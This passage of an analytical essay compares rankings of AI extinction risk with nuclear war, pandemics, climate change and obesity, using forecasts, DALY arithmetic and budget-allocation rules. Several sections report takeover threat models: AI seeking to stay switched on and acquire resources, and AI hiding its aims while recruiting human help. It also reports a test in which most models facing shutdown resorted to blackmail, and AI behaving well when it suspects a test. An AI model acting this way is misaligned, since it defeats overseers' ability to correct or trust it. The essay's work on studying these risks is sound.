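Climate change may also rank too low. Europa Press notes that the estimate covers only direct harm that researchers can measure now, such as deaths from extreme heat and dirty air, and leaves out drought, displacement and effects on mental health. For AI, the Commission took the odds from existing forecasts, because hardly any of the harm in that figure can be measured today. If it had also used forecasters' guesses about the chance of a famine or a war that warming helped to cause, its climate figure would presumably have been higher.

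The exclusions raise a similar difficulty. Following its own rule, the Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely before 2100. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known living things, against which immune systems might have no defence. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of a podcast with Murray from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that mirror life was too early to include. Yet the Commission did count AI takeover, although no AI system capable of it exists yet either. The most likely reason is that forecasts of extinction from AI were available and forecasts for mirror life were not.

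### What "malicious AI" covers

The category is wider than its label, which suggests people using AI to do harm. Kanem's main example at the launch, the building of biological weapons, fits the label. But Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, quotes a passage of the report on loss of control, in which AI systems set themselves goals that lead to "human disempowerment or elimination". This could happen without anyone intending harm. The category also covers attacks on financial systems and AI-generated falsehoods that spread through medicine and politics.

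Murray discussed much the same dangers in the interview and seemed to think loss of control was the hardest to prevent. Governments could watch who buys the ingredients for a pathogen, and hospitals could make their systems more resilient. Murray said that the big companies were trying to keep AI under control, but that they all argued that competition with China stopped anyone from slowing down.

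Counting AI-designed diseases under AI makes the odds that the Commission took from forecasters harder to interpret. The list has an entry for natural pandemics but none for engineered ones, so a disease designed with AI belongs under AI, and one designed without it has no obvious place. The forecasters had answered separate questions about AI and engineered diseases. Some may have counted AI-designed diseases under engineered diseases, in which case the Commission's AI figure leaves out part of the danger that Kanem emphasised.

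### Extinction odds from 2022

No historical record exists from which to model extinction, so the Commission relied on forecasts. It gives a 0.4 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 according to superforecasters, and 3 percent according to AI specialists. Anderson traced both numbers to the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament of 2022, which the Commission's report does not name. (Cribb gives the AI experts' collective figure as 10 percent, but 3 percent is the one that matches the tournament.)

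A report from October 2026 therefore ranks AI partly on forecasts that were finished a month before ChatGPT came out. The forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and they had said that faster progress would make them more worried. By their own reasoning, their estimates should have risen since 2022, and so should the Commission's figure for AI.

It's less certain that the 2022 tournament participants would give higher numbers today. The median answer in Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers did not change between 2016 and 2023. People at AI companies can be much more pessimistic. Anderson notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10 percent, more than three times what the tournament's specialists gave for the rest of the century. That is one person's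 view, and it doesn't show how the 2022 participants would answer now.

The age of the estimates matters less for the other threats on the list. The figures for obesity and smoking, for example, come from models that Murray's institute built on health data from 204 countries and territories, and these trends have run for decades and change little in four years. AI has probably changed the most of the 17 threats since 2022.

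### What a small chance of extinction costs in DALYs

An illustrative calculation, which is not the Commission's own, shows how an unlikely disaster can end up beside a common illness. Suppose 8 billion people are alive and have 35 healthy years left on average. If they all died at once, the loss would be 8 billion × 35, or 280 billion DALYs. The expected loss is that total multiplied by the chance of its happening:

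- at the superforecasters' 0.4 percent, about 1.1 billion DALYs
- at the AI experts' 3 percent, about 8.4 billion DALYs

AI barely makes the list under the first figure, ranking below climate change, but it ranks not far behind nuclear war under the second. The superforecasters' odds of 0.0043 percent for asteroids, eruptions and similar hazards combined give only 12 million DALYs, so it was reasonable to leave those hazards out. The chance of extinction from AI would have to be a little over 8 percent to match obesity's 23.1 billion DALYs.

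Murray told the interviewer that it "probably" did not matter whether the risk was 1, 5 or 10 percent. He was not asked about ranking, and his point is fair as a reason to take AI seriously. But the percentage greatly affects where AI falls on the list. The same calculation gives 2.8 billion DALYs at 1 percent and 28 billion at 10 percent, and the 10 percent figure would put AI above obesity.

The 8.4 billion is still not strictly comparable with the obesity figure, because it counts the whole expected loss from AI rather than only the losses that policy could avoid. If good policy could lower the chance of extinction from 3 percent to 2 percent, the avoidable part would be 2.8 billion. So the Commission's 10.4 billion depends both on how dangerous it thought AI was and on how safe it thought the best plausible future would be.

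People will almost certainly lose a great many healthy years to obesity, and better data can narrow the estimate. The 8.4 billion figure for AI is a probability-weighted average, and the actual loss from extinction will be either zero or about 280 billion. A government that mainly wants to avoid the worst case could sensibly give AI more weight than this average suggests, while one that wants to be confident that its spending will achieve something could give it less.

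Thirty-five years per person may also be too few. Europa Press reports that preventing nuclear war would avoid about 133 million deaths and the 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 70 DALYs per death. The number is probably this high partly because burden-of-disease researchers measure an early death against an ideal lifespan of close to 90 years, rather than against the healthy years the person could have expected. Injuries and hunger among survivors would add more. At 70 DALYs per person, the illustrative figures double, and the experts' 3 percent comes to 16.8 billion DALYs, slightly more than low education.

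### Counting people who are not born yet

DALYs are a poor measure of extinction. They include the years that a dead person would have lived, but not the lives of children whom that person would have had. They can even make a smaller population look like an improvement. Dockrill explains that better education lowers the future burden of disease partly by slowing population growth, since people who are never born cannot fall ill. This is harmless in an analysis of schooling, but taken literally, the same method would count an extinction in 2025 as preventing most of the 246 billion DALYs that the Commission expects by 2100, a conclusion no commissioner would accept.

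Including future generations changes the ranking. Suppose that 100 million people are born each year, which is fewer than now, and that each would have 60 healthy years. Each year of births then adds 6 billion healthy years, and a thousand years add 6 trillion. A 0.4 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 24 billion healthy years, a little more than the loss from obesity. A 3 percent chance is an expected loss of 180 billion, nearly eight times the loss from obesity. Obesity could also harm people after 2100, but later generations can deal with that themselves, whereas an extinction this century would be permanent.

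Counting future generations would also move AI well ahead of nuclear war, which the Commission's figures put almost level with it. Cribb reports a range of outcomes for a nuclear war from no deaths to fewer than 5,000 survivors, and most of the expected harm seems to come from the middle of that range. With 8 billion people alive, the tournament's odds of extinction from nuclear war imply an average of 6 million deaths on the superforecasters' figures and 44 million on the experts'. Both are far below the Commission's 133 million, so the rest must come from wars that leave many survivors. Those wars matter much less than extinction if future generations count, and both groups of forecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

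This argument also has weaknesses. Many people think that never being born harms nobody, and if they are right, the Commission's ranking can stand. The thousand-year horizon is also arbitrary. If some other disaster is likely to end humanity within two centuries anyway, the figures for future generations shrink to a fifth, and AI, at 0.4 percent, again ranks below obesity.

### How four other reviews treat AI

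In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security to have such risks assessed. In RAND's resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined six threats and judged that nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI were becoming more dangerous.

According to the World Academy of Art and Science, the 2026 report from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, covers five subjects: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe,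 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

| Review | Outcome considered | Period | Whose judgement | AI risk counted | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet Commission, 2026 | Avoidable loss of healthy life | 2025 to 2100 | Health researchers, with forecasts from 2022 | Misuse and loss of control | Top tier, but fourth at best by avoidable loss |
| RAND, 2024 | Worldwide damage to civilisation, or extinction | Mainly the coming decade | RAND researchers | AI in general | One of six, and rising |
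| Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Global catastrophe, and gaps in international governance | None set | Invited specialists | Military decisions only | One of five |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Harm to a large share of world GDP, population or natural resources | Two years and ten years | People from many professions | Any harmful result of AI | 30th over two years, 5th over ten |
| Doomsday Clock, 2026 | Human-made global catastrophe | None set | A board of scientists and security specialists | Several, including corrupted information | No separate reading |

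The Forum's survey gives the clearest evidence that the time horizon matters. The same respondents assessed 33 risks over two years and over ten, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 25 places higher over ten years, the largest rise of any risk. Respondents apparently expect the worst of AI's effects to come later, rather than considering AI a minor problem. The consultancy Eurasia Group, whose list covers a single year, did not make AI the heading of any of its top five risks for 2026.

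Other dangers can also rank higher over a longer horizon. Cribb describes climate change as a third possible cause of extinction, but only after 2100, so a commission that looked 300 years ahead might have listed it alongside AI and nuclear war.

The top of the Forum's list differs from the top of the Commission's because the two rank different outcomes. A Forum risk only has to damage a large share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, and a trade war can do that. "Geoeconomic confrontation", which covers tariffs and sanctions, ranked first for the two-year period. Respondents score how severe each risk would be over a given period. They don't multiply a small probability of extinction by eight billion deaths, so the scale offers no natural way to compare a 3 percent chance of extinction with tariffs that already exist.

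The Foundation chose asteroids because it is interested in governance. Countries already coordinate their response to a possible impact but have nothing comparable for most other dangers, so asteroids are a useful example even though the risk is tiny. They hardly matter for the Commission's purpose, which was to find where policy could save the most healthy life.

The result also depends on whom a reviewer consults, though it is hard to say by how much. In the Commission's report, AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction is almost eight times that of superforecasters. The Forum's respondents come from many professions, and most have no special reason to have thought about loss of control. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin, and its Clock began in 1947 as a warning about nuclear weapons. Its keepers have since added climate change, biological threats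 and AI, but they publish a single time for all of them. The move from 89 seconds to midnight in 2025 to 85 in 2026 shows that they thought the world had become more dangerous, but not how much of the change was due to AI.

Finally, the reviewers mean different things by AI. Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) argues that the chance to govern these systems is shrinking, because armed forces are building them into their command structures and will find them hard to remove. Some uses fall under several sets of rules and others under none, and no single international body is in charge. These concerns don't depend on AI ever escaping human control, and the chapter's place in the report doesn't indicate how likely that is.

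The Forum's AI category is very broad, but much of the harm that people associate with AI appears under other headings. In its ranking of risks over two years, misinformation came second and AI thirtieth. HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026) records that another Lancet Commission, on misinformation, has cited the fact that the Forum ranked misinformation above extreme weather and armed conflict as a short-term threat. People spread plenty of falsehoods without AI, but chatbots and fake videos now make it easier. The Bulletin's board, by contrast, discusses false information as part of the AI problem, and worries that it will make nuclear war and other urgent threats harder to deal with.

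If an AI system gave a false warning of attack and a government launched its missiles in response, the Commission would probably count the deaths under nuclear war and the Forum under armed conflict. The Foundation could put them in either of two chapters.

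## Does AI add a separate risk, or change the size of the others?

AI does both. A system that escaped human control would be a new danger, but AI could also make nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, and it could help people prevent either one. These effects are hard to separate because a system out of control would be an agent that might itself use bombs or diseases to kill people.

### Cause, multiplier and remedy

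The argument that AI adds a separate risk is that a machine could cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own goal, without a war or outbreak coming first. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces this argument to two ideas. The first is that an extremely intelligent system can have any goal, even a pointless one such as making paperclips. The second is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. A sufficiently capable paperclip-maker might therefore kill people without malice, because they could turn it off or because it had another use for their resources.

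In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues doubt that AI adds a separate risk of extinction. They argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep them alive. Killing everyone would make sense only once machines ran the whole supply chain from mining to chip factories, and people could step in at many points before then. They think a flawed and not very clever system connected to nuclear weapons is a likelier cause of mass death. If they are right, AI matters mainly because it increases the existing danger from nuclear weapons. But dependence on people only gives a hostile system a reason to wait, and the chances to step in help only if people are willing to use them, which is hard when each step towards automation makes money.

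AI could also increase the other risks while people remain in charge of it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that an AI arms race between two nuclear states could turn military and make a first strike more likely. Better cyber-espionage could have the same effect. In November 2025, RAND researchers judged that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, since leaders usually try to contain crises and nuclear deterrence still discourages aggression. The two views are compatible, because AI could raise the probability of war while leaving it low.

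*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity on how language models could change the risk of epidemics. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

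An experiment in 2025 was more reassuring. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. About 6.6 percent of the internet-only group finished the three main tasks, against 5.2 percent of the group with models, so the models gave no measurable help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. Their median guesses were 12 percent for the internet-only group and 27 percent for the group with models. After learning the real figures, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a later trial found that newer models made novices five times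 as successful. The models in the trial date from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

The hopeful possibility, that AI reduces the other risks, has the least evidence behind it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that a superintelligence whose goals matched ours could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Richards and colleagues expect ordinary AI to help with clean power and climate analysis. Their prediction is easier to believe, partly because it doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligence safely first.

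### Is a pandemic made with AI an AI risk?

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 8 percent, divided among the five possibilities below. The numbers are invented, and at most one of the five can happen. One rule is to classify each catastrophe by what kills people. The other is to classify it under AI if it would not have happened without AI.

| What happens | Chance | Filed by what kills people | Filed by whether AI was needed |
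|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control and kills people by some new means | 2% | AI | AI |
| Somebody uses AI to create a disease | 2% | Pandemics | AI |
| A disease spreads that has nothing to do with AI | 1% | Pandemics | Pandemics |
| AI turns a crisis into a nuclear war | 1% | Nuclear war | AI |
| A nuclear war starts without AI | 2% | Nuclear war | Nuclear war |
| **Total for AI** | | **2%** | **5%** |
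| **Total for pandemics** | | **3%** | **1%** |
| **Total for nuclear war** | | **3%** | **2%** |
| **All catastrophes** | **8%** | **8%** | **8%** |

AI is the smallest risk under the first rule and the largest under the second, even though the underlying risks are the same. Each rule is consistent, but mixing them can count the same risk twice. For instance, one specialist might put AI at 5 percent, while two others put pandemics and nuclear war at 3 percent each. Adding these gives 11 percent, which is too high because it counts the AI-made disease and the AI-made war twice.

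The biosecurity survey's risk estimate can be split the same way. If models gained the abilities in question, the full 1.5 percent could be counted as pandemic risk, or 1.2 percentage points could be assigned to AI and 0.3 to pandemics.

Real lists have this problem too. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which experts judged 24 AI risks over the next five years. They gave a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe to "dangerous capabilities" and 21 percent to a category covering cyberattacks and weapons. Both categories include the development of weapons, so adding the two figures would count some disasters twice. The study also set a low bar for catastrophe, since $100 billion in losses was enough. The Lancet Commission put AI-designed diseases under "malicious AI", which makes its AI entry look larger than it would in a list sorted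 by cause of death.

Which rule to use depends on who is asking. A health ministry deciding how much protective equipment to store needs the total risk from pandemics, whether or not AI contributed to them. A regulator deciding whether to release a model needs to know about everything the model might cause. The choice of rule doesn't change the value of a particular policy. If better disease surveillance halved the risk from both kinds of pandemic in the table, it would remove 1.5 points of risk under either rule.

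### RAND's search for a way AI could kill everyone

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The study did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this by examining three dangers that AI might exploit.

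- Nuclear weapons probably could not do it, even if AI launched every warhead in the world. The result would be a cataclysm, but some people would live through it.
- Pathogens plausibly could. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off, and even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000.
- Ordinary global warming could not, since people would move to places that were still habitable. But there are greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide, and the team thought that deliberately producing them on a large scale could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

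Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI system could succeed only if it aimed to cause extinction, gained control of the physical systems involved, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going after the people who maintained it were gone. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, but Vermeer thought it plausible that somebody could build a system that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

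This is less comforting than the team's initial hypothesis, since the analysis ruled out only one of the three routes. The scenarios also bear on whether AI is a separate risk, because in each one AI kills people through a danger already on the usual lists of existential risks. Vermeer therefore recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would make people safer even if AI never attacked anyone.

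The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods that RAND's researchers could think of. It also argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system might take control after similarly limited violence, and could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

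One reader objected that this changes the question, and that the Observatory should at least have offered a method that RAND had missed. That's fair about extinction. Rotterdam isn't a great comparison either, because the Germans had an army ready to occupy the country, and an AI system would need some equivalent. But the Observatory is right that RAND chose a narrow question. A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition even if everybody lived, and a study that counts only deaths can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

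### How far AI resembles a bomb or a virus

People who list AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics often want to apply the policies used for those risks to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The nuclear comparison has obvious weaknesses, but how much they matter depends on what it is used for.

There is much more physical evidence of the harm that nuclear weapons and pandemics can do than of the harm from losing control of AI. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities in 1945, and the influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. The evidence for loss of control comes mostly from tests. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic placed sixteen models from several developers in a simulated company and threatened to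 shut them down. Most of them tried to blackmail the executive responsible. This is evidence about what models might attempt, but not about whether they could overpower anyone. The gap in evidence is smaller for extinction, because no war or disease has come close to killing everyone, and scientists who model nuclear winter still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

A capable AI system might be able to read the strategy for defending against it, and might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Warheads and viruses cannot plan, although a virus can evolve around a vaccine. In this respect AI is more like a hostile government than like the weapons a government owns. For this reason, some strategists have borrowed ideas from deterrence. Hatz describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states would each be able to sabotage the other's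 AI infrastructure, so that neither would dare to race for superintelligence. That threat is meant to deter governments, and whether anyone could deter the AI itself is a separate question.

The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is probably weakest on commercial benefit. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses some military power, but its hospitals and offices run as before. AI is a general-purpose technology, so a country that gave it up would lose a great deal that people want. Vermeer makes this point when he rejects a shutdown of AI, which he thinks would make sense only if people didn't care much about its benefits. In this respect, nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Hatz's review includes a plan called "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, that would give countries a share of AI's benefits and restrict its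 dangerous uses.

Control of AI is also more widely shared. Nine states own all the nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, whereas a model can spread cheaply once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. Dangerous pathogens fall in between, because they can be copied, but only with laboratory work. Governments can track the advanced chips needed to train the largest models, much as they track uranium, but they can do little about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

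The risks also differ in how much warning they give. Physicists discovered fission in 1938 and the first bomb exploded in 1945, so a few people had about seven years to see what might be coming. Today a missile could arrive within half an hour of its launch, while a pandemic usually gives weeks or months of warning. Nobody knows how much warning AI would give. Richards and colleagues expect a long series of visible steps, but people who fear a sudden takeover think the most important step could happen inside a company before outsiders knew about it.

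Nuclear history can still be useful where the two technologies differ, because some of its lessons depend on how governments behave. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Hatz reports that some researchers draw the lesson for AI that a country will not accept an agreement that locks in its rival's lead.

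### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

AI could cause an existential catastrophe in at least two quite different ways, though most comparisons treat it as a single risk. Kasirzadeh calls them decisive and accumulative. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

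Kasirzadeh illustrates the gradual kind with a scenario set in 2040, in which no single AI system sets out to destroy anything. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and badly secured household devices give criminals a way into larger networks. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into wars.

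Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. COVID-19 is a weak example, though, because the world economy also recovered, and connections help recovery as well as spread damage. The scenario makes a global catastrophe easy to imagine, but it gives less reason to think the collapse would be permanent.

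Even so, the distinction is a problem for any list with a single entry for AI. Most of the deaths in the 2040 scenario come from war and the failure of basic services, so a historian might never name AI as the cause. Many of the earlier steps are also listed as separate risks elsewhere, as misinformation is in the World Economic Forum's ranking. A list that counts only sudden takeovers under "AI" will therefore divide the gradual path among other headings, with no total for it. If two forecasters both put the risk from AI at 3 percent, one may mean a rogue superintelligence and the other a slow breakdown.

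The two paths also call for different precautions. For the sudden path, Kasirzadeh suggests central oversight of the most advanced systems, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For the gradual path, Kasirzadeh suggests a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that run across many banks. A government that funded only central oversight could control its leading AI companies well and still miss the gradual risk.

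### Does AI's help with other dangers justify hurrying?

If a safe superintelligence could prevent wars and pandemics, each year without one leaves people exposed to dangers it might have removed. Bostrom compares building one to heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient, but the untreated disease will, and waiting for a better surgeon is also risky.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that AI immediately kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when x is below about 97 percent.

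That figure comes almost entirely from the cure for ageing, and has little to do with war or disease outbreaks. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give a limit of 33 percent. The model also counts only the average lifespan, so it would rate as worthwhile a deal that killed 96 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each, which hardly anybody would accept. Bostrom also presents more realistic models, which allow for safety research and for people caring less about their thousandth year than their next one. In many of these, the best course is to build the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Where waiting is worthwhile, the best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the danger is very high and safety improves slowly.

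Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this sort of acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries about being killed by AI before turning 65, so the objection doesn't come only from people who put future generations ahead of those now alive.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reaches a more cautious view by looking only at existential risks. Some of these, such as asteroids and nuclear war, build up a little every year, but most of the danger from AI would come around the time the first superintelligence appeared, and more preparation could make that moment safer. McAleese guesses that each year of safety research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. By Ord's figures, nature, nuclear war and environmental damage together add only about 0.003 percent a year, so a year's delay spent on safety research would remove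 about 300 times as much risk as it added.

The comparison changes when McAleese includes engineered pandemics and other new technologies, whose combined risk is about 8 percent over the century on Ord's estimates. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percent a year. If another year of safety work reduced risk by one percentage point, the benefit would still be about twelve times the risk from these other technologies during that year. But the one-point figure is a guess, and if the true benefit were a tenth as large, the two would nearly cancel out.

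Double counting matters here as well. McAleese treats the 8 percent as separate from AI, though some of those engineered pandemics might happen only because AI helped someone create them. Developing AI faster would also bring that danger forward, and it would arrive before the protection if models could help an attacker before they could help stop one.

Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and McAleese is about whether to count ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a year's delay cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the 8 billion people alive, on average. Waiting would therefore save slightly more lives even on the assumption most favourable to speed, that superintelligence would have prevented all 62 million deaths. On the same assumption, a cut of half a point would save fewer people than would die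 during the delay. But if future generations also count, a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any delay.

Some of the protection is also available without taking the risk. McAleese favours slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer, an approach called differential technological development. Governments could use existing AI to spot outbreaks or design vaccines, and could reduce their nuclear arsenals without AI.

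## How should effort be divided when several risks are neglected at once?

One simple rule is to divide spending on existential risks in proportion to how likely each one is. By the estimates of Ord, the tournament experts and the superforecasters, AI would get between two-thirds and four-fifths of a budget shared with engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The rule assumes that money reduces each risk equally well, which nobody has shown, and it doesn't determine how large the budget should be. If the world spends far too little on all three risks, increasing the total may matter more than how it is divided.

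### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A common way to compare problems is to estimate how much good one more dollar or year of work would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three factors. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, adapted the method from one that the funder Coefficient Giving created.

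- **Importance** is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- **Tractability** is the fraction of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources going into it.
- **Neglectedness** is how few resources the problem gets now, and so how large a percentage increase one more dollar would be.

The factors multiply because the units cancel:

good per extra dollar = (good ÷ fraction solved) × (fraction solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

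If the world spends $100 million a year on a risk with a 3 percent chance of happening, and doubling that would remove a tenth of the risk, each extra million removes a thousandth of it on average, or 0.003 percentage points. If the world already spent $10 billion and doubling that would still remove a tenth, each extra million would remove only a hundredth as much. If nobody had any idea how to reduce the risk, the tractability would be zero and so would the product, however large and neglected the risk was. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as a difficult case. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes work on preventing it, but many scientists think prevention is very hard.

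The factors vary so much that 80,000 Hours scores them on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. It considers the choice between two problems close if their totals differ by three points or less, which is a factor of about 32. The experts and the superforecasters both rate extinction from AI as about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, a gap of only 1.4 points. If the two risks were equally tractable and equally neglected, 80,000 Hours would therefore call the choice between them close. Ord's hundredfold gap equals four points, which is just enough for reasonable confidence in the choice.

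The results also depend on how broadly each problem is defined. "Malaria" scores better than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Similarly, a narrow project on one kind of AI failure could beat "nuclear war" merely because it is narrow. *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. That worry seems fair when people use neglectedness as a shortcut, since it is much easier to find out that a problem has a low budget than to estimate the chance that more money would work.

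### A rule for dividing a budget

The three factors measure the value of the next dollar spent on a risk. Dividing a whole budget also requires an estimate of how fast returns fall as spending grows. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that in a field with many different problems, each doubling of resources tends to produce the same benefit. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally valuable to solve. Each batch would do the same amount of good but cost ten times as much as the one before. There is some evidence for this pattern. For example, American regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly steady pace while resources for research grew exponentially.

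Suppose that each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of today's risk, say a tenth, and that this fraction is the same for every risk. Let *p* be the size of a risk and *x* the amount the world spends on it.

1. An extra 1 percent of spending removes the same small fraction of any risk, so the reduction in percentage points is proportional to *p*.
2. A dollar is a larger percentage increase where spending is low, so the reduction that one more dollar buys is proportional to *p*/*x*.
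3. If *p*/*x* is higher for AI than for nuclear war, moving a dollar from nuclear war to AI lowers the total risk. No such move can help once *p*/*x* is equal for every risk.
4. In the best budget, therefore, *x* is proportional to *p*, and a risk three times as large gets three times the money.

(If each doubling instead removes a tenth of whatever risk is left, the shares should match the risks that remain after the spending.)

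The table applies the rule to the three sets of estimates. It treats Ord's figures as if they measured the same thing as the others, although his also cover outcomes other than extinction.

| Estimates | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Sum of the three risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 74.6% | 24.6% | 0.7% | 13.4% |
| Tournament experts | 65.9% | 22.0% | 12.1% | 4.55% |
| Superforecasters | 81.9% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 0.46% |

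AI gets the largest share in every row. Its share is highest under the superforecasters' figures, even though they were the least worried about AI, because they were even less worried about the other two risks. Second place depends on whose estimates are used. Under Ord's figures, engineered pandemics would get a quarter of the money and nuclear war almost nothing, while under the superforecasters' figures, nuclear war would get seven times as much as engineered pandemics.

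These are shares of the world's total spending on the three risks, including current spending. The next dollar should go to whichever risk is furthest below its share, which may not be the largest risk.

AI's first place also depends on counting only extinction or near-extinction. If the rule used the superforecasters' odds of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, nuclear war would get 58 percent of the money and AI 31 percent. A government that mainly wants to protect its living citizens has good reason to use those figures.

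The weakest assumption is that doubling the effort removes the same fraction of every risk. If it doesn't, each risk's share should be proportional to *p* times the fraction removed. Using the experts' or the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear war would deserve a larger share than AI if doubling the effort removed a little over five times as large a fraction of the nuclear risk as of the AI risk. That is quite possible, since diplomats have decades of experience with arms control and nobody has had to control a superintelligence. Using Ord's estimates, the fraction would have to be a hundred times as large, which is much harder to believe. The superforecasters put nuclear war first when they divided an imaginary $50 billion, perhaps because they thought money would achieve more there, or because they cared about more than extinction.

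Returns may also fall more slowly in a young field. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt cites a count of scientists by Roland Wagner-Döbler, in which the number of first-rate contributors to new fields grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If the benefits of spending on these risks grew the same way, the best shares would be proportional to the squares of the risks, and AI's share, based on the experts' figures, would rise from 66 to 87 percent.

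Sometimes the first dollars spent on a project achieve very little, as when a research programme is useless below a certain size. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, found that in such cases a small enough budget should go to a single project. A small foundation that split its money 66, 22 and 12 percent could end up with three programmes too small to work.

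### Surviving all of them

The rule treats the risks as if they could simply be added up. Strictly they can't be, because humanity has to survive every one of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving them all is

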